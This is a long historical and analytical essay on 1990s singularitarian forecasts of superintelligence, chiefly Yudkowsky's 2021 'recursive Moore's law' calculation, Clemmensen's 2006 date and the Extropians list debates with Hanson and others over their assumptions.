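# Early singularitarian forecasts that superintelligence would arrive in the 2000s, 2010s or by 2021

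## The singularity idea and the dates in circulation by 1996

Between 1996 and 2001, a few transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, forecast that machines would overtake human intelligence within a decade or two, and named specific years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was seventeen when he published his first date, gave 2021, then 2008, and by 2001 a range from 2005 to 2020. Dan Clemmensen, an engineer about thirty years older, gave 2006. Both men wrote on the same mailing list and called the event the singularity. A singularitarian, as they used the word, is someone who thinks the singularity is possible and desirable and works to bring it about. All of those years have now passed, so readers can compare each argument with what happened.

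Yudkowsky and Clemmensen drew on previously published ideas: Vernor Vinge's definition of the singularity, I. J. Good's argument for runaway improvement, and Hans Moravec's practice of predicting dates from a hardware trend.

### What Vinge meant by the word

Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, used "singularity" for the creation of intelligence greater than human. He set out the idea in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), which he first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium that March. He chose the name because he thought human forecasting would break down at that point. He argued that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can run "what if" simulations in their heads, while evolution has to try things out on living animals. A machine that ran such simulations much faster would outpace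 people in the same way.

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled an earlier use of the word by John von Neumann, who spoke in conversation of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress. Vinge himself considered the superhuman mind the essential part of the singularity, and expected only a glut of technical riches without it.

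Later writers call such a mind a superintelligence, meaning one that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity," a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity," a mind of a better kind. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, which might never reach a human insight even if it ran at very high speed for a thousand years. Trends in computer speed are therefore directly relevant to dating weak superhumanity, but much less useful for dating the strong kind.

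Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Researchers might build a computer that was awake and superhumanly intelligent. A large network, together with its users, might "wake up". Links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence through networks and interfaces would be much easier than building pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human. All but the biological route depend largely on better hardware, which is why his essay could rely so heavily on a hardware forecast.

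### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good had described the mechanism in the 1960s, in a passage that Vinge quoted at length. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself, and each of its successors could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

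Good's reasoning includes no estimate of how long each step would take, and it leads to an explosion only if each improvement makes the next one easy enough to find. If the difficulty of improving designs grows faster than the designers' intelligence, improvement continues but slows down. Good treated the explosion as beyond question and, in the passage Vinge quoted, did not argue against the possibility of a slowdown.

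Forecasters who accepted this argument only had to estimate when a machine would first be about as capable as a human, because superintelligence would follow soon afterwards. Vinge made this step explicit, writing that if people can create human equivalence in a machine at all, there is little doubt that they can construct something more intelligent shortly thereafter. Most of the dates from 1996 onwards rely on the same step.

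### Moore's law and Moravec's method

Forecasters could use Moore's law to answer that question with a number. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on the chip with the lowest cost per transistor was roughly doubling every year. People soon used his name for a looser pattern. In the version given in the Wikipedia article *Moore's Law*, computing power per unit of cost doubles every 24 months, which is a 32-fold increase in ten years. The "law" describes what an industry had managed so far, and extending it twenty or thirty years ahead is an assumption.

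In his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec used the trend in computing power to forecast when computers would match the human brain. His method uses three numbers: an estimate of the brain's operations per second, the operations per second of a computer at a given price today, and the time it takes for the computer figure to double. Dividing the brain's figure by the computer's gives the factor by which computers must improve. The wait is the number of doublings needed to reach that factor, multiplied by the doubling time. If the factor is 1,000 and computing power doubles every two years, the wait is about ten doublings, or twenty years.

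Part of the method's appeal is that a large error in the brain estimate changes the predicted date only modestly. If computing power doubles every two years, underestimating the brain's computing needs tenfold makes the forecast less than seven years too early, and underestimating them a thousandfold makes it about twenty years too early.

Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need 10 teraops, or ten trillion operations per second. If the rate of improvement continued, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that power before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. That 10,000-fold drop in price equals a little over thirteen doublings of computing power per dollar, which over twenty years implies a doubling about every eighteen months.

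Readers still disagree about what Moravec was dating. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) includes an imaginary dialogue in which Moravec projects "strong AI" for about 2010 and gets a lecture on the difficulty of forecasting. In the comments, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called this uncharitable. He quoted the passage about the two computers and read Moravec as expecting transformative effects from AI between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, skimmed the book again and found that it predicted human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer in forty years and machines that surpass people in every important way within fifty. Counted from 1988, those periods end in 2028 and 2038.

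The passage Christiano quoted supports the narrower reading, since it begins with an "if" and concerns the price of a computer. But the phrase "human equivalence" invites the wider one. Strictly, it means that a computer matches the estimated raw processing power of a brain, and writers of the period often assumed that AI would match human ability at that point. Matching human ability also requires suitable software, and the hardware trend gives no information about that.

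### Vinge's window, 2005 to 2030

Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He knew of the writer Charles Platt's criticism that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years from now" can be repeated indefinitely without being proved wrong, so Vinge gave specific dates and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

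His main ground was the steadiness of progress in hardware over the previous few decades, for which he cited Moravec. He also reported on a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation had held in August 1992 on how to build a machine that thinks. The participants broadly agreed that a mind can run on something other than a biological brain. They disagreed about how much computing a brain does:

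- A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of 1,000 of it.
- The majority accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware parity was ten to forty years away.
- Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which might leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion.

Counted from 1992, the majority view gives 2002 to 2032, very close to Vinge's window. Vinge did not say he derived the window from that estimate, but it is hardly independent support for Moravec, since Vinge took both the trend and the estimate from the same source. The two minority views show how much the date depended on the brain figure. At one doubling every two years, a factor of 1,000 takes twenty years and a factor of ten billion takes about sixty-six. The latter would put parity in the late 2050s.

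Vinge thought the singularity might never happen, rather than just be delayed, if neurons really were so powerful or if the physicist Roger Penrose or the philosopher John Searle was right that machine minds are impractical. Engineers would then be unable to automate the design work needed to keep improving hardware, and the performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s. This is one of the few places in this literature where an author said in advance what evidence would count against his forecast.

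Vinge expected the software to require tricky work with many false starts, so he inferred that self-aware machines would arrive only after computer hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. This is a reason to date the event later than the point when hardware merely matches the brain, though Vinge did not say how many years later.

Vinge's estimate took little account of politics, because he held that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it would only give that advantage to someone else. He also thought the decisive step might surprise the researchers who took it, which allowed for the possibility that it would come with little warning. In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk in July 2010, Vinge (2010) repeated and stood by the 2005 and 2030 limits.

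### The Extropians

The people who turned this material into nearer and more exact dates met mostly through the Extropians, a transhumanist movement that grew up around the magazine *Extropy*. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) gives a short history of the movement. Max More, a philosopher, and his co-editor T. O. Morrow published 50 copies of the first issue in 1988. An email list followed in 1991, a first conference in 1994 and a website in 1996, and the magazine had several thousand subscribers when it moved to the web in 1997. More and his readers meant "extropy" as the opposite of entropy. They were interested in life extension, cryonics (freezing the dead in hope of later revival), machine intelligence and space travel, and most of them were radical libertarians who wanted little or no government.

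Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, knew several of them and wrote as a critic. He thought the movement gave its members a simple, optimistic picture of the world, much as religions do, though he noted that its leading figures disagreed with one another. He connected it with well-known figures including Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Eric Drexler, who had proposed molecular nanotechnology, machines that would build products and copies of themselves atom by atom. The general press had also covered the movement by then. In Britain, The Observer (1995) put it on a cover and reported that More, an Englishman, had changed his name from Max O'Connor.

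Vinge's singularity was a regular topic on the email list. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to have the idea discussed more carefully than casual conversation allowed. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, thirteen did, Vinge replied, and the argument then moved to the Extropians list for two weeks in September. He invited Good, Moravec and Drexler. He also invited Clemmensen and Yudkowsky, which suggests that people in these circles took them seriously, whatever they thought of their forecast dates.

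Yudkowsky was younger by a generation. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives his date of birth as 11 September 1979, so he was seventeen when he announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the Extropians on 18 November 1996, in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996). He described the essay as an attempt to impress on readers how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. Its interim advice on the meaning of life was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. In the version reproduced in the blog post *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*, the essay opens with a calculation based on computing speeds that ends in 2021.

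In 1999 Yudkowsky started a separate list for singularitarians. In his announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he described the Extropians list as its original parent, as much as anything was. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. Its original purpose was to build what Yudkowsky called a seed AI, a program that begins less able than a human and repeatedly improves its own design until it exceeds human intelligence. This is Good's chain with an earlier starting point, before the machine has matched human intelligence.

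When he rejoined the list after an absence, Clemmensen (2001) wrote in *Re-introducing Dan Clemmensen* that he was a systems architect in data communications, working for a company that was building a very large internet router. He also said that in 1996 he had predicted a singularity no later than 2006. That autumn, someone on the list wondered whether young people expect faster change than people who have been adults for decades. Clemmensen replied that he was in his fifties and expected the singularity sooner than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky (2001) relayed the exchange in *Re: Posthuman Politics*.

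In *Paths to the Singularity* (1996), last revised in April of that year, Clemmensen expected the first superhuman intelligence to be a collaboration between one or more people and software running on the internet, close to the route Vinge had considered easiest. The paper places the singularity in the near future but names no year. The date comes from his later statements, including *Re: We're stuck with each other* (2002), where he recalled the original prediction as "within ten years" of 1996.

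### The dated claims

These authors did not always mean the same thing by a date. Some of their figures are plain forecasts. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, named a most probable year and a year by which he was sure the event would have happened. Other figures are ranges or probability curves, such as the one Yudkowsky (2001) described in an earlier post in the *Posthuman Politics* thread. This report takes one range, from January 2001, second-hand from *When Singularity?* by Smigrodzki (2002), who had searched the list's archives for it.

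In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set a target date by which he wanted to build a seed AI, before more destructive technologies arrived, chiefly molecular nanotechnology. He stated that this was not the most likely date. When he announced the plan to the Extropians on 1 January 2000, in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, he made the target conditional on getting started soon.

Yudkowsky also used the label "CRNS", which he spelled out in *Re: Singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 1999) as "Current Rate No Singularity". A CRNS date is the year a technology would arrive at the present pace if no other transforming technology came first, so it does not forecast the singularity itself.

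| Author | Year made | Date given | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | Before 2010 in a $10 million supercomputer; by 2030 in a $1,000 computer | Forecast of hardware, if the trend continued |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005–2030 | Range |
| Clemmensen | 1996 | No later than 2006 | Forecast, as a latest date |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | 2021 | Forecast, calculated from computing speeds |
| Yudkowsky | 1997 | 2008; by 2025 at the latest | Forecast, as a most probable year with an outer limit |
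| Yudkowsky | 1999 | 2020 | CRNS date |
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | Target |
| Yudkowsky, as found by Smigrodzki | January 2001 | 2008–2025 | Range |
| Yudkowsky | 15 October 2001 | Peak at 2008–2010, below 5% at 2005 and 2020 | Forecast, as a probability curve |
| Yudkowsky | 16 October 2001 | 2005–2020, or 2005–2025 without an organised drive | Range, holding nine-tenths of the probability |

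## The 1996 calculation that gave 2021

Yudkowsky traced "Staring into the Singularity", the essay behind the 2021 date, to a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled that when he read Vinge's sentence about the singularity, he agreed at once and knew how he would spend the rest of his life. He published the essay a few months later. In its opening lines, he gets the 2021 date by starting with Moore's law and replacing the human researchers with machines.

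### The shrinking doublings

Yudkowsky put the argument to the Extropians two days before he announced the essay. In the thread *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Hanson had pointed to the gap in Good's argument, that getting smarter might become harder faster than intelligence grows. Yudkowsky replied on 16 November 1996 that speed alone would outrun any such rise in difficulty, and called the mechanism "recursive Moore's Law". It works as follows:

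1. Human researchers take two years to double computing speed. Yudkowsky treats this as a fixed amount of work, "two years of work", rather than as a fixed stretch of the calendar.
2. AIs that think at human speed take over the research. Their first doubling also takes two years.
3. The AIs move to the new computers and think twice as fast. They get through the next two years of work in one calendar year.
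4. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three months, and so on.

Yudkowsky's term for the researcher's own time is "subjective" years. A mind running at twice human speed lives through two subjective years in one calendar year. Each doubling always costs two subjective years, while the calendar intervals shrink by half each time:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years. When a quantity goes to infinity at a finite point, mathematicians call that point a singularity, and Yudkowsky used the word in this sense as well as in Vinge's.

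The total of four years assumes that the AIs finish each doubling before they move to faster machines. If they upgraded continuously, their speed S, relative to a human's, would follow dS/dt = (ln 2 / 2)S² and reach infinity after about 2.9 years. This hardly changes the forecast, because most of the forecast period comes before the series starts, while computers are still catching up with the brain at the ordinary rate.

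Yudkowsky also described a milder effect that needs no feedback. He reasoned, in a passage of the essay quoted in *Singularity* (Hanson, 1998), that once human-equivalent computers exist, the planet's thinking capacity is the number of humans plus the number of computers, and that ten years later humans are a tiny part of the total. He called even the four-year explosion "fairly pessimistic" because it improves only the speed of thought, not its quality.

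### What happens in 2021, and when Yudkowsky wrote it

The 2005 blog post *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity* reproduces the opening lines, in which Yudkowsky invites the reader to plug in current computing speeds, the current doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power. The numbers then "match in: 2021". He gives no values for the three inputs in those lines and does not say which event he is dating.

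AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* follows the usual reading, which makes 2021 the year of the singularity. Subtracting the four years of the series puts human equivalence in about 2017. However, the three inputs are those of Moravec's method, which gives only the year when a computer matches a brain. On that reading, human equivalence comes in 2021 and the explosion ends in 2025. The word "match" favours this second reading. The worked examples below use the usual dates of 2017 and 2021; the second reading makes every date four years later.

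At one doubling every two years, computers improve about 1,400-fold between 1996 and 2017 and about 5,800-fold between 1996 and 2021. If Yudkowsky made the calculation in 1996, his estimate of the brain's computing power must have exceeded the power of his reference computer by roughly one of these factors.

Yudkowsky may have made the calculation after 1996. The passage that Hanson quoted in September 1998 has computers reaching human equivalence "at around 2035", which would put the end of the series in 2039. Yudkowsky revised the essay several times and published the best-known version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), on 27 May 2001. AI Impacts cites that version for the 2021 date but lists it under 1996, the year of the first version. A commenter on LessWrong's *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications* could find no copy older than one Yudkowsky had updated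 in 2000.

The shrinking doublings therefore certainly date from 1996, the 2035 figure from September 1998 at the latest, and the 2021 figure from May 2001 at the latest. Hanson quoted a different passage from the opening, so the essay may have contained both years for a time. It seems more likely that Yudkowsky brought the date forward, but the surviving quotations are not enough to confirm this.

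A shorter doubling time would explain most of the difference. Reaching 2035 from 1996 takes nineteen or twenty doublings at two years each. At eighteen months each, the same number of doublings ends in about 2025. Michael Lorrey, another list member, had told Yudkowsky in November 1996 that the correct interval was eighteen months, and Yudkowsky was using that figure by September 1998. Lowering the brain estimate about sixfold would account for the remaining four years.

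### How much the brain estimate moves the date

As in Moravec's method, if the estimate of the brain's computing power is too low by a factor of k, human equivalence arrives log₂ k doublings later. The series still adds four years after that, so the final date moves back by the same amount as human equivalence.

| Brain's true requirement, relative to the estimate | Human equivalence | End of the series |
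|---|---|---|
| One-thousandth | 1997 | 2001 |
| As estimated | 2017 | 2021 |
| 10 times | 2024 | 2028 |
| 1,000 times | 2037 | 2041 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2057 | 2061 |

Published estimates of the brain's computing power differed by at least a factor of a thousand. Moravec's 1988 figure was 10¹³ operations per second. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997) used a later Moravec estimate of 10¹⁴, or about 1,000 operations per second for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons. In the *SingularityisNear Appendix*, the mathematical appendix to his 2005 book, Ray Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does, and thought that simulating every neuron and connection would take more. The 10¹⁶ figure is about ten doublings above Moravec's 1988 figure.

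Eugene Leitl, who replied to Yudkowsky on the list in November 1996, was far more pessimistic. He judged that a desktop computer of the day equalled about 100 neurons running in real time. A brain has 10¹¹ neurons, so the gap is a factor of a billion, or thirty doublings, which puts a human-equivalent desktop machine in about 2056. Leitl also denied that the doublings were continuing as claimed. Memory bandwidth was hardly rising, he wrote, and bloated software was using up the gains in processor power. He expected one more jump when massively parallel machines became common, after which progress would halt at the limits of chip-making until nanotechnology arrived.

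A thousandfold uncertainty about the brain could move the date by 20 years either way. That is a wide margin for a forecast that names a single year only 25 years ahead, and it comes from only one of the three inputs.

### Matching hardware and matching ability

Hanson answered the 1996 post within a day, in two numbered sentences. He wrote that computer power does not equal smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that computer power would double every two subjective years. The first objection concerns when the series can start, and the second what happens after that.

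William Kitchen, another subscriber, thought the first objection did not apply, because the scenario assumes that computers have already reached roughly human intelligence, and from then on speed alone would be enough. Kitchen was right about the three-line argument in the post, which includes no date. But Hanson's objection applies in full to the essay's date of 2021, because Yudkowsky calculated it from raw processing power, so it depends on AI being ready when the hardware is.

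Other forecasters who extrapolated hardware allowed time for the software. Waltz's 1988 article *The Prospect for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*, listed by AI Impacts, put human-level hardware in 2017, the year implied by the usual reading of Yudkowsky's date. Waltz thought human-level AI might take another twenty years. In a 2015 talk on the same list, Sutton gave software an even chance of following within a decade of sufficient hardware. Adding these delays to Yudkowsky's calculation, without changing the brain estimate, moves the end of the series to between 2031 and 2041.

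Yudkowsky did not think that software would appear automatically. In September 1998 he told the list that, given computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could build an intelligence with greater-than-human scientific ability within five years. He thought it would take about ten years with much less computing power. A substantial fraction of the 1998 internet would be enough, he said, and in that sense humanity had "passed the point of no return in 1996". On this account, matching the brain's hardware is neither necessary nor sufficient for AI. The essay's calculation measures something he did not regard as the main obstacle.

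### Researchers already use computers

On the second objection, Yudkowsky wrote that "constant, unenhanced minds" had overseen the doublings so far, and he inferred that the pace would change once the minds ran on the improving machines. Kitchen replied that computers were already helping to improve computers. Chip designers used simulators, layout programs, design checkers and compilers, which improved as computers did. The number of designers had also risen considerably over the previous few decades. Yet computing power had kept doubling at a roughly steady rate. Kitchen expected the doubling interval to remain constant after AIs joined in, though it might be shorter.

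Damien Sullivan made the same point when the argument resumed on the list in September 1998. Engineers use each chip to design a faster one, and he doubted that anyone could have built the chips of the day without their predecessors, at least within two years. He accepted that this loop would continue but asked why it should become explosive when it had so far been exponential. He also thought it misleading to compare all the world's computing with all its human thought, because people spend most of their thinking on seeing, hearing, talking and office politics, and very little on chip design.

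Hanson tried to turn the essay into a testable model. Yudkowsky seemed to assume that the pace of improvement rises in proportion to the thinking devoted to it, but Hanson could not tell whether that meant thinking by chip researchers or by all of computer-aided humanity. If it meant everyone, the model did not fit history, since the human population grew for a very long time while computing hardware did not improve. If it meant researchers, the doubling time should have fallen as their numbers grew over the previous half century. Hanson did not believe it had fallen in proportion, though he had no figures and asked the list for some. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers the next year would make hardware improve twice as fast.

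The comparison with headcount is imperfect. Ten people cannot always do in a month what one person does in ten months, because they duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. A researcher who thinks ten times faster avoids much of that. A reasonable answer to Kitchen and Sullivan is that better tools speed up only part of a designer's work, and the human part limits overall progress. Replacing the human would remove that limit, so past progress with human designers is weak evidence of how fast progress would be without them.

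Still, the objection damages the idea that a doubling costs a constant two years of work. If more designers with better tools have needed the same two years each time, the amount of work per doubling has been rising. Suppose each doubling takes r times as much work as the one before. The AIs' speed doubles every time, so the calendar interval changes by a factor of r/2:

- With r = 1, which is Yudkowsky's assumption, the intervals halve and add up to four years.
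- With r = 1.5, they shrink by a quarter each time and add up to eight years.
- With r = 2, every doubling takes two years, exactly as before, and there is no explosion.
- With r above 2, progress slows down.

So Hanson's original worry was sound. If a task's difficulty more than doubles at each step, it grows faster than speed does, contrary to Yudkowsky's claim that speed beats a task "no matter how it scales up". A moderate rise in difficulty delays the explosion without preventing it. The outcome depends on how fast difficulty rises, which nobody in the exchange had measured.

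Kurzweil's equations show that feedback can accelerate progress without ever making it infinite. He made the growth of knowledge proportional to the speed of computers multiplied by the resources people devote to computing. Computer speed rises with knowledge, while the resources grow exponentially on their own. Knowledge then grows at a double exponential rate, so its doubling time keeps shrinking, but the amount of knowledge is finite on every date. Yudkowsky's series reaches infinity because the faster computers produced by the research also carry out the research.

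### The parts of the work that thought cannot hurry

Even if each doubling needs the same amount of thought, some of the work is not thought. Companies have to build chip factories, make the chips and run physical tests. Suppose a fraction b of each two-year doubling takes the same calendar time however fast the designers think. After n doublings, the next one takes

2b + 2(1 − b)/2ⁿ years.

Only the second term shrinks towards zero, so the doubling time never falls below 2b years. Infinitely many doublings then take infinitely long, so the series no longer has an end date.

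If b = 0.25, six months of every two years are beyond the designers' control. The doublings take 24 months, 15 months, 10.5 months and 8.25 months, and approach six months each, so progress levels off at four times the speed of Moore's law. After eight years computers are about 1,000 times faster than at the start. The unobstructed series would have passed that point just before the four-year mark and gone to infinity moments later.

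| Fraction b that cannot speed up | Shortest doubling time | Years to a 1,000-fold gain | Years to a 1,000,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.01 | 7 days | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.25 | 6 months | 8 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 1 year | 12 | 22 |
| 1 | 2 years | 20 | 40 |

Any b above zero removes the mathematical singularity, but progress would still be extremely fast if b were very small. With b at one per cent, there would be a millionfold improvement in less than four and a half years, which would look like an explosion to anyone living through it. With b at one half, the outcome is close to what Kitchen expected, a shorter but constant doubling time. The dispute is therefore about how much of chip-making consists of waiting, and whether fast-thinking designers could find ways to wait less.

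*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a recent paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes the same issue in terms of generation time, the time one trip round the feedback loop takes. Growth can be faster than exponential while the generation time is falling, but that phase probably ends when the generation time can fall no further. The paper concludes that this makes growth with a vertical asymptote, which would reach infinity on a particular date, somewhat less likely.

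Yudkowsky's answer to this problem was nanotechnology. In the 1998 exchange he wrote that the singularity would come between an hour and a year after the first AI of greater-than-human ability, much sooner than the four years in his own series. He based this on "fast infrastructures", machines able to build new hardware almost as quickly as an AI could design it. He said he had only an amateur's grasp of the subject and relied on Drexler's assurance that such machines were possible. If they are, b is close to zero and the objection is much weaker. Otherwise the AI has to wait for ordinary factories to build its hardware.

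Faster computers may also yield less than proportional gains in what researchers can achieve. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy claims that computing power has sharply diminishing returns in most of the things people care about, and its example from AI is the ratings of chess programs. Chess is a doubtful test because the Elo rating scale is logarithmic, so a steady gain in points multiplies the odds of winning against a fixed opponent. The post's other example, health, is more persuasive, because finding a drug with a faster computer does not shorten trials on patients.

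### What Yudkowsky claimed for the calculation

When Hanson criticized the essay's argument in September 1998, Yudkowsky replied that he had meant it to illustrate explosive growth and positive feedback, and that recursive Moore's law was not plausible as an actual scenario. He saw no justification for assuming that the eighteen-month doubling time would continue forever, or that AIs would have exactly the same abilities and doubling time as people.

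He still considered it useful as a "least-case argument". The scenario omitted nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought, all of which he expected to speed things up. If even this simpler scenario led to a singularity, the real course of events would too. He argued that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made, and people no longer have any reason to expect progress to stay at a speed they find comfortable.

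Hanson rejected this later the same day. He argued that a least case has to err on the slow side in every respect, and that he and Sullivan had just given reasons to think this one might be greatly optimistic. Yudkowsky would have to answer those reasons before anyone could accept the scenario as a lower bound. Hanson added that it was by far the most technical argument about timing he had found on Yudkowsky's web pages. Yudkowsky replied that the detailed case was in another document, "Coding a Transhuman AI", which was too long to post to the list.

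Hanson had the stronger argument. Leaving out nanotechnology does slow the scenario, but assuming that each doubling takes the same effort and that there are no physical delays speeds it up, and Yudkowsky did not estimate which effect is larger. His appeal to positive feedback is also inconclusive because, as Sullivan had pointed out, feedback can produce ordinary exponential growth.

Readers went on treating the series as a projection. In August 2001 Charles Hixson reread the essay and redid the calculation in the thread *The Dazzle Effect*. He took a doubling time of eighteen months as of that March, halved it repeatedly, and found that the curve would go vertical in March 2004. Yudkowsky objected that the passage was "a metaphor, not a projection", and that the doubling time could start shrinking only once human-equivalent AI researchers were running on existing chips. In the version of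 the essay he had revised that May, he still told readers to plug in the numbers and gave 2021 as the result.

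## The earlier dates of 1997 and 1998: 2005, 2006 and 2008

In October 1997, eleven months after he first posted the argument about shrinking doublings, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that the singularity would most probably come in 2008. Clemmensen had already said it would come by 2006, and in 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that a single breakthrough could bring it forward to 2005. Yudkowsky got 2008 by extrapolating other people's forecasts, and the case for 2005 and 2006 depended on how much could follow from one discovery, so neither man reached these dates by comparing computers with brains.

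The exchange began in a thread about *The Spike*, a book on the singularity by the Australian writer Damien Broderick, which drew on the list's discussions from the previous year. Clemmensen said he appeared in it often, mostly because he was the most radical "singularitan", having predicted in May 1996 that the singularity would occur within a decade. Yudkowsky disputed that he was the most radical, writing that they both believed it could happen at any time. Clemmensen said he had not remembered Yudkowsky being in the "any day now" camp. Yudkowsky explained that he meant this more as a potential than as a probability. He calculated the most probable date using what he called his "oddest calculating method yet".

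### Extrapolating the forecasts

Yudkowsky reckoned that between 1980 and 1995 the "E.T.S." (apparently the estimated time of the singularity) had moved from 2035 to 2020, one year earlier for every year that passed. If that continued, the estimated date would arrive in 2008.

Write F(t) for the date that forecasters give in year t:

F(t) = 2035 − (t − 1980)

The singularity arrives when the forecast date equals the current year, so F(t) = t. That gives 2t = 4015 and t = 2007.5, which Yudkowsky rounded to 2008. The wait fell from 55 years in 1980 to 25 years in 1995, or two years each year, because a year passed and forecasters moved the date a year earlier.

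This reasoning is partly sound, because a forecaster who can already tell that he will later bring his date forward should do so now. If Yudkowsky had known in 1997 that informed opinion would end up at 2008, he would have had no reason to keep to 2018, the year on his line for 1997. But he had only two data points, which always fit a straight line, and no third to check it against. The line also tracks opinions about the singularity, which could be wrong even if everyone came to expect it the next year.

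A steady Moore's law could not have produced the trend either. If computers keep doubling at the expected rate, each year shortens the wait by one year and the predicted date stays the same. The date moves earlier only if hardware improves faster than expected or forecasters lower their estimate of how much computation the brain does. If faster hardware alone explains the change, the doubling time has to keep falling. Suppose it was two years in 1995, so that the 25-year wait contained 12.5 doublings. For the predicted date to keep moving one year earlier each year, the doubling time would have to fall to about 17 months by 2001, 11 months by 2005 and 5 months by the start of 2007, and reach zero in the middle of that year.

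Some acceleration did seem to be under way. Broderick posted a passage from his book in which Moravec reported that personal computers had gone from 10 million instructions per second in 1993 to over 100 million in 1997. At that pace, a doubling about every 14 months, the 12.5 doublings would take fifteen years and end in 2010. This would have been a better argument for a date near 2008 than the one Yudkowsky gave, though it extrapolates fifteen years from only four years of fast growth.

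### The remembered forecast of 2035

Hal Finney, a programmer who worked on the encryption software PGP, replied the same day. He wanted evidence that anyone in 1980 had predicted a date 55 years ahead, and he doubted that anyone had heard of the singularity then. Yudkowsky had lent out his books, so he answered from memory that Vinge had originated the concept in 1979 and that Moravec had made the first calculation of when human-equivalent AI would arrive, getting 2035. He thought Moravec did this around 1980, though it could have been 1984. Finney looked up Moravec's *Mind Children* and pointed out that its two dates, 2010 and 2030, were only 22 and 42 years away when the book appeared.

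Moravec's papers from the period support Finney. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) estimated that a typical computer was a millionth as powerful as a brain. A $10 million machine was already 100 times more powerful than that, which left a factor of 10,000. Because the cost of computing had been falling tenfold every five years, he expected the remaining gap to close in twenty years, producing a human-equivalent supercomputer by the start of the twenty-first century.

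He based his forecast for intelligence itself on an analogy with evolution, which took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, a similar period to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million years to reach people. Engineers had electronic switching by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent" machines by 1980, so by analogy they should have truly smart ones by 2010. In another paper, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he made the bolder claim that the hardware gap could close in ten years.

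Moravec's dates moved later between the 1970s and the mid-1980s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in 1974 he had thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could provide the computing power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he expected no such programme and estimated about twenty years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. By the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely, so he worked out when ordinary researchers could afford the hardware and arrived at 2020 or 2030. He had become less hopeful about funding, but his view of the chips had changed much less. When he redid the calculation in the 1990s, he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold. Computers had also been getting cheaper faster than before, so the date for a $1,000 machine again came out at about 2030.

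Yudkowsky's method is very sensitive to the choice of the first forecast. The table changes only that forecast and keeps his 1995 figure of 2020, for which he named no source.

| Earlier forecast | Year in which forecast and calendar meet |
|---|---|
| 2035, made in 1980 (Yudkowsky's recollection) | 2007.5 |
| 2035, made in 1984 (his alternative year) | 2005.6 |
| 2030, made in 1988 (Moravec, $1,000 computer) | 2005.3 |
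| 2010, made in 1978 (Moravec, "truly smart machines") | 2055.7 |
| 2010, made in 1988 (Moravec, $10 million computer) | Never |

In the last row the forecast date recedes by ten years in seven, faster than time passes.

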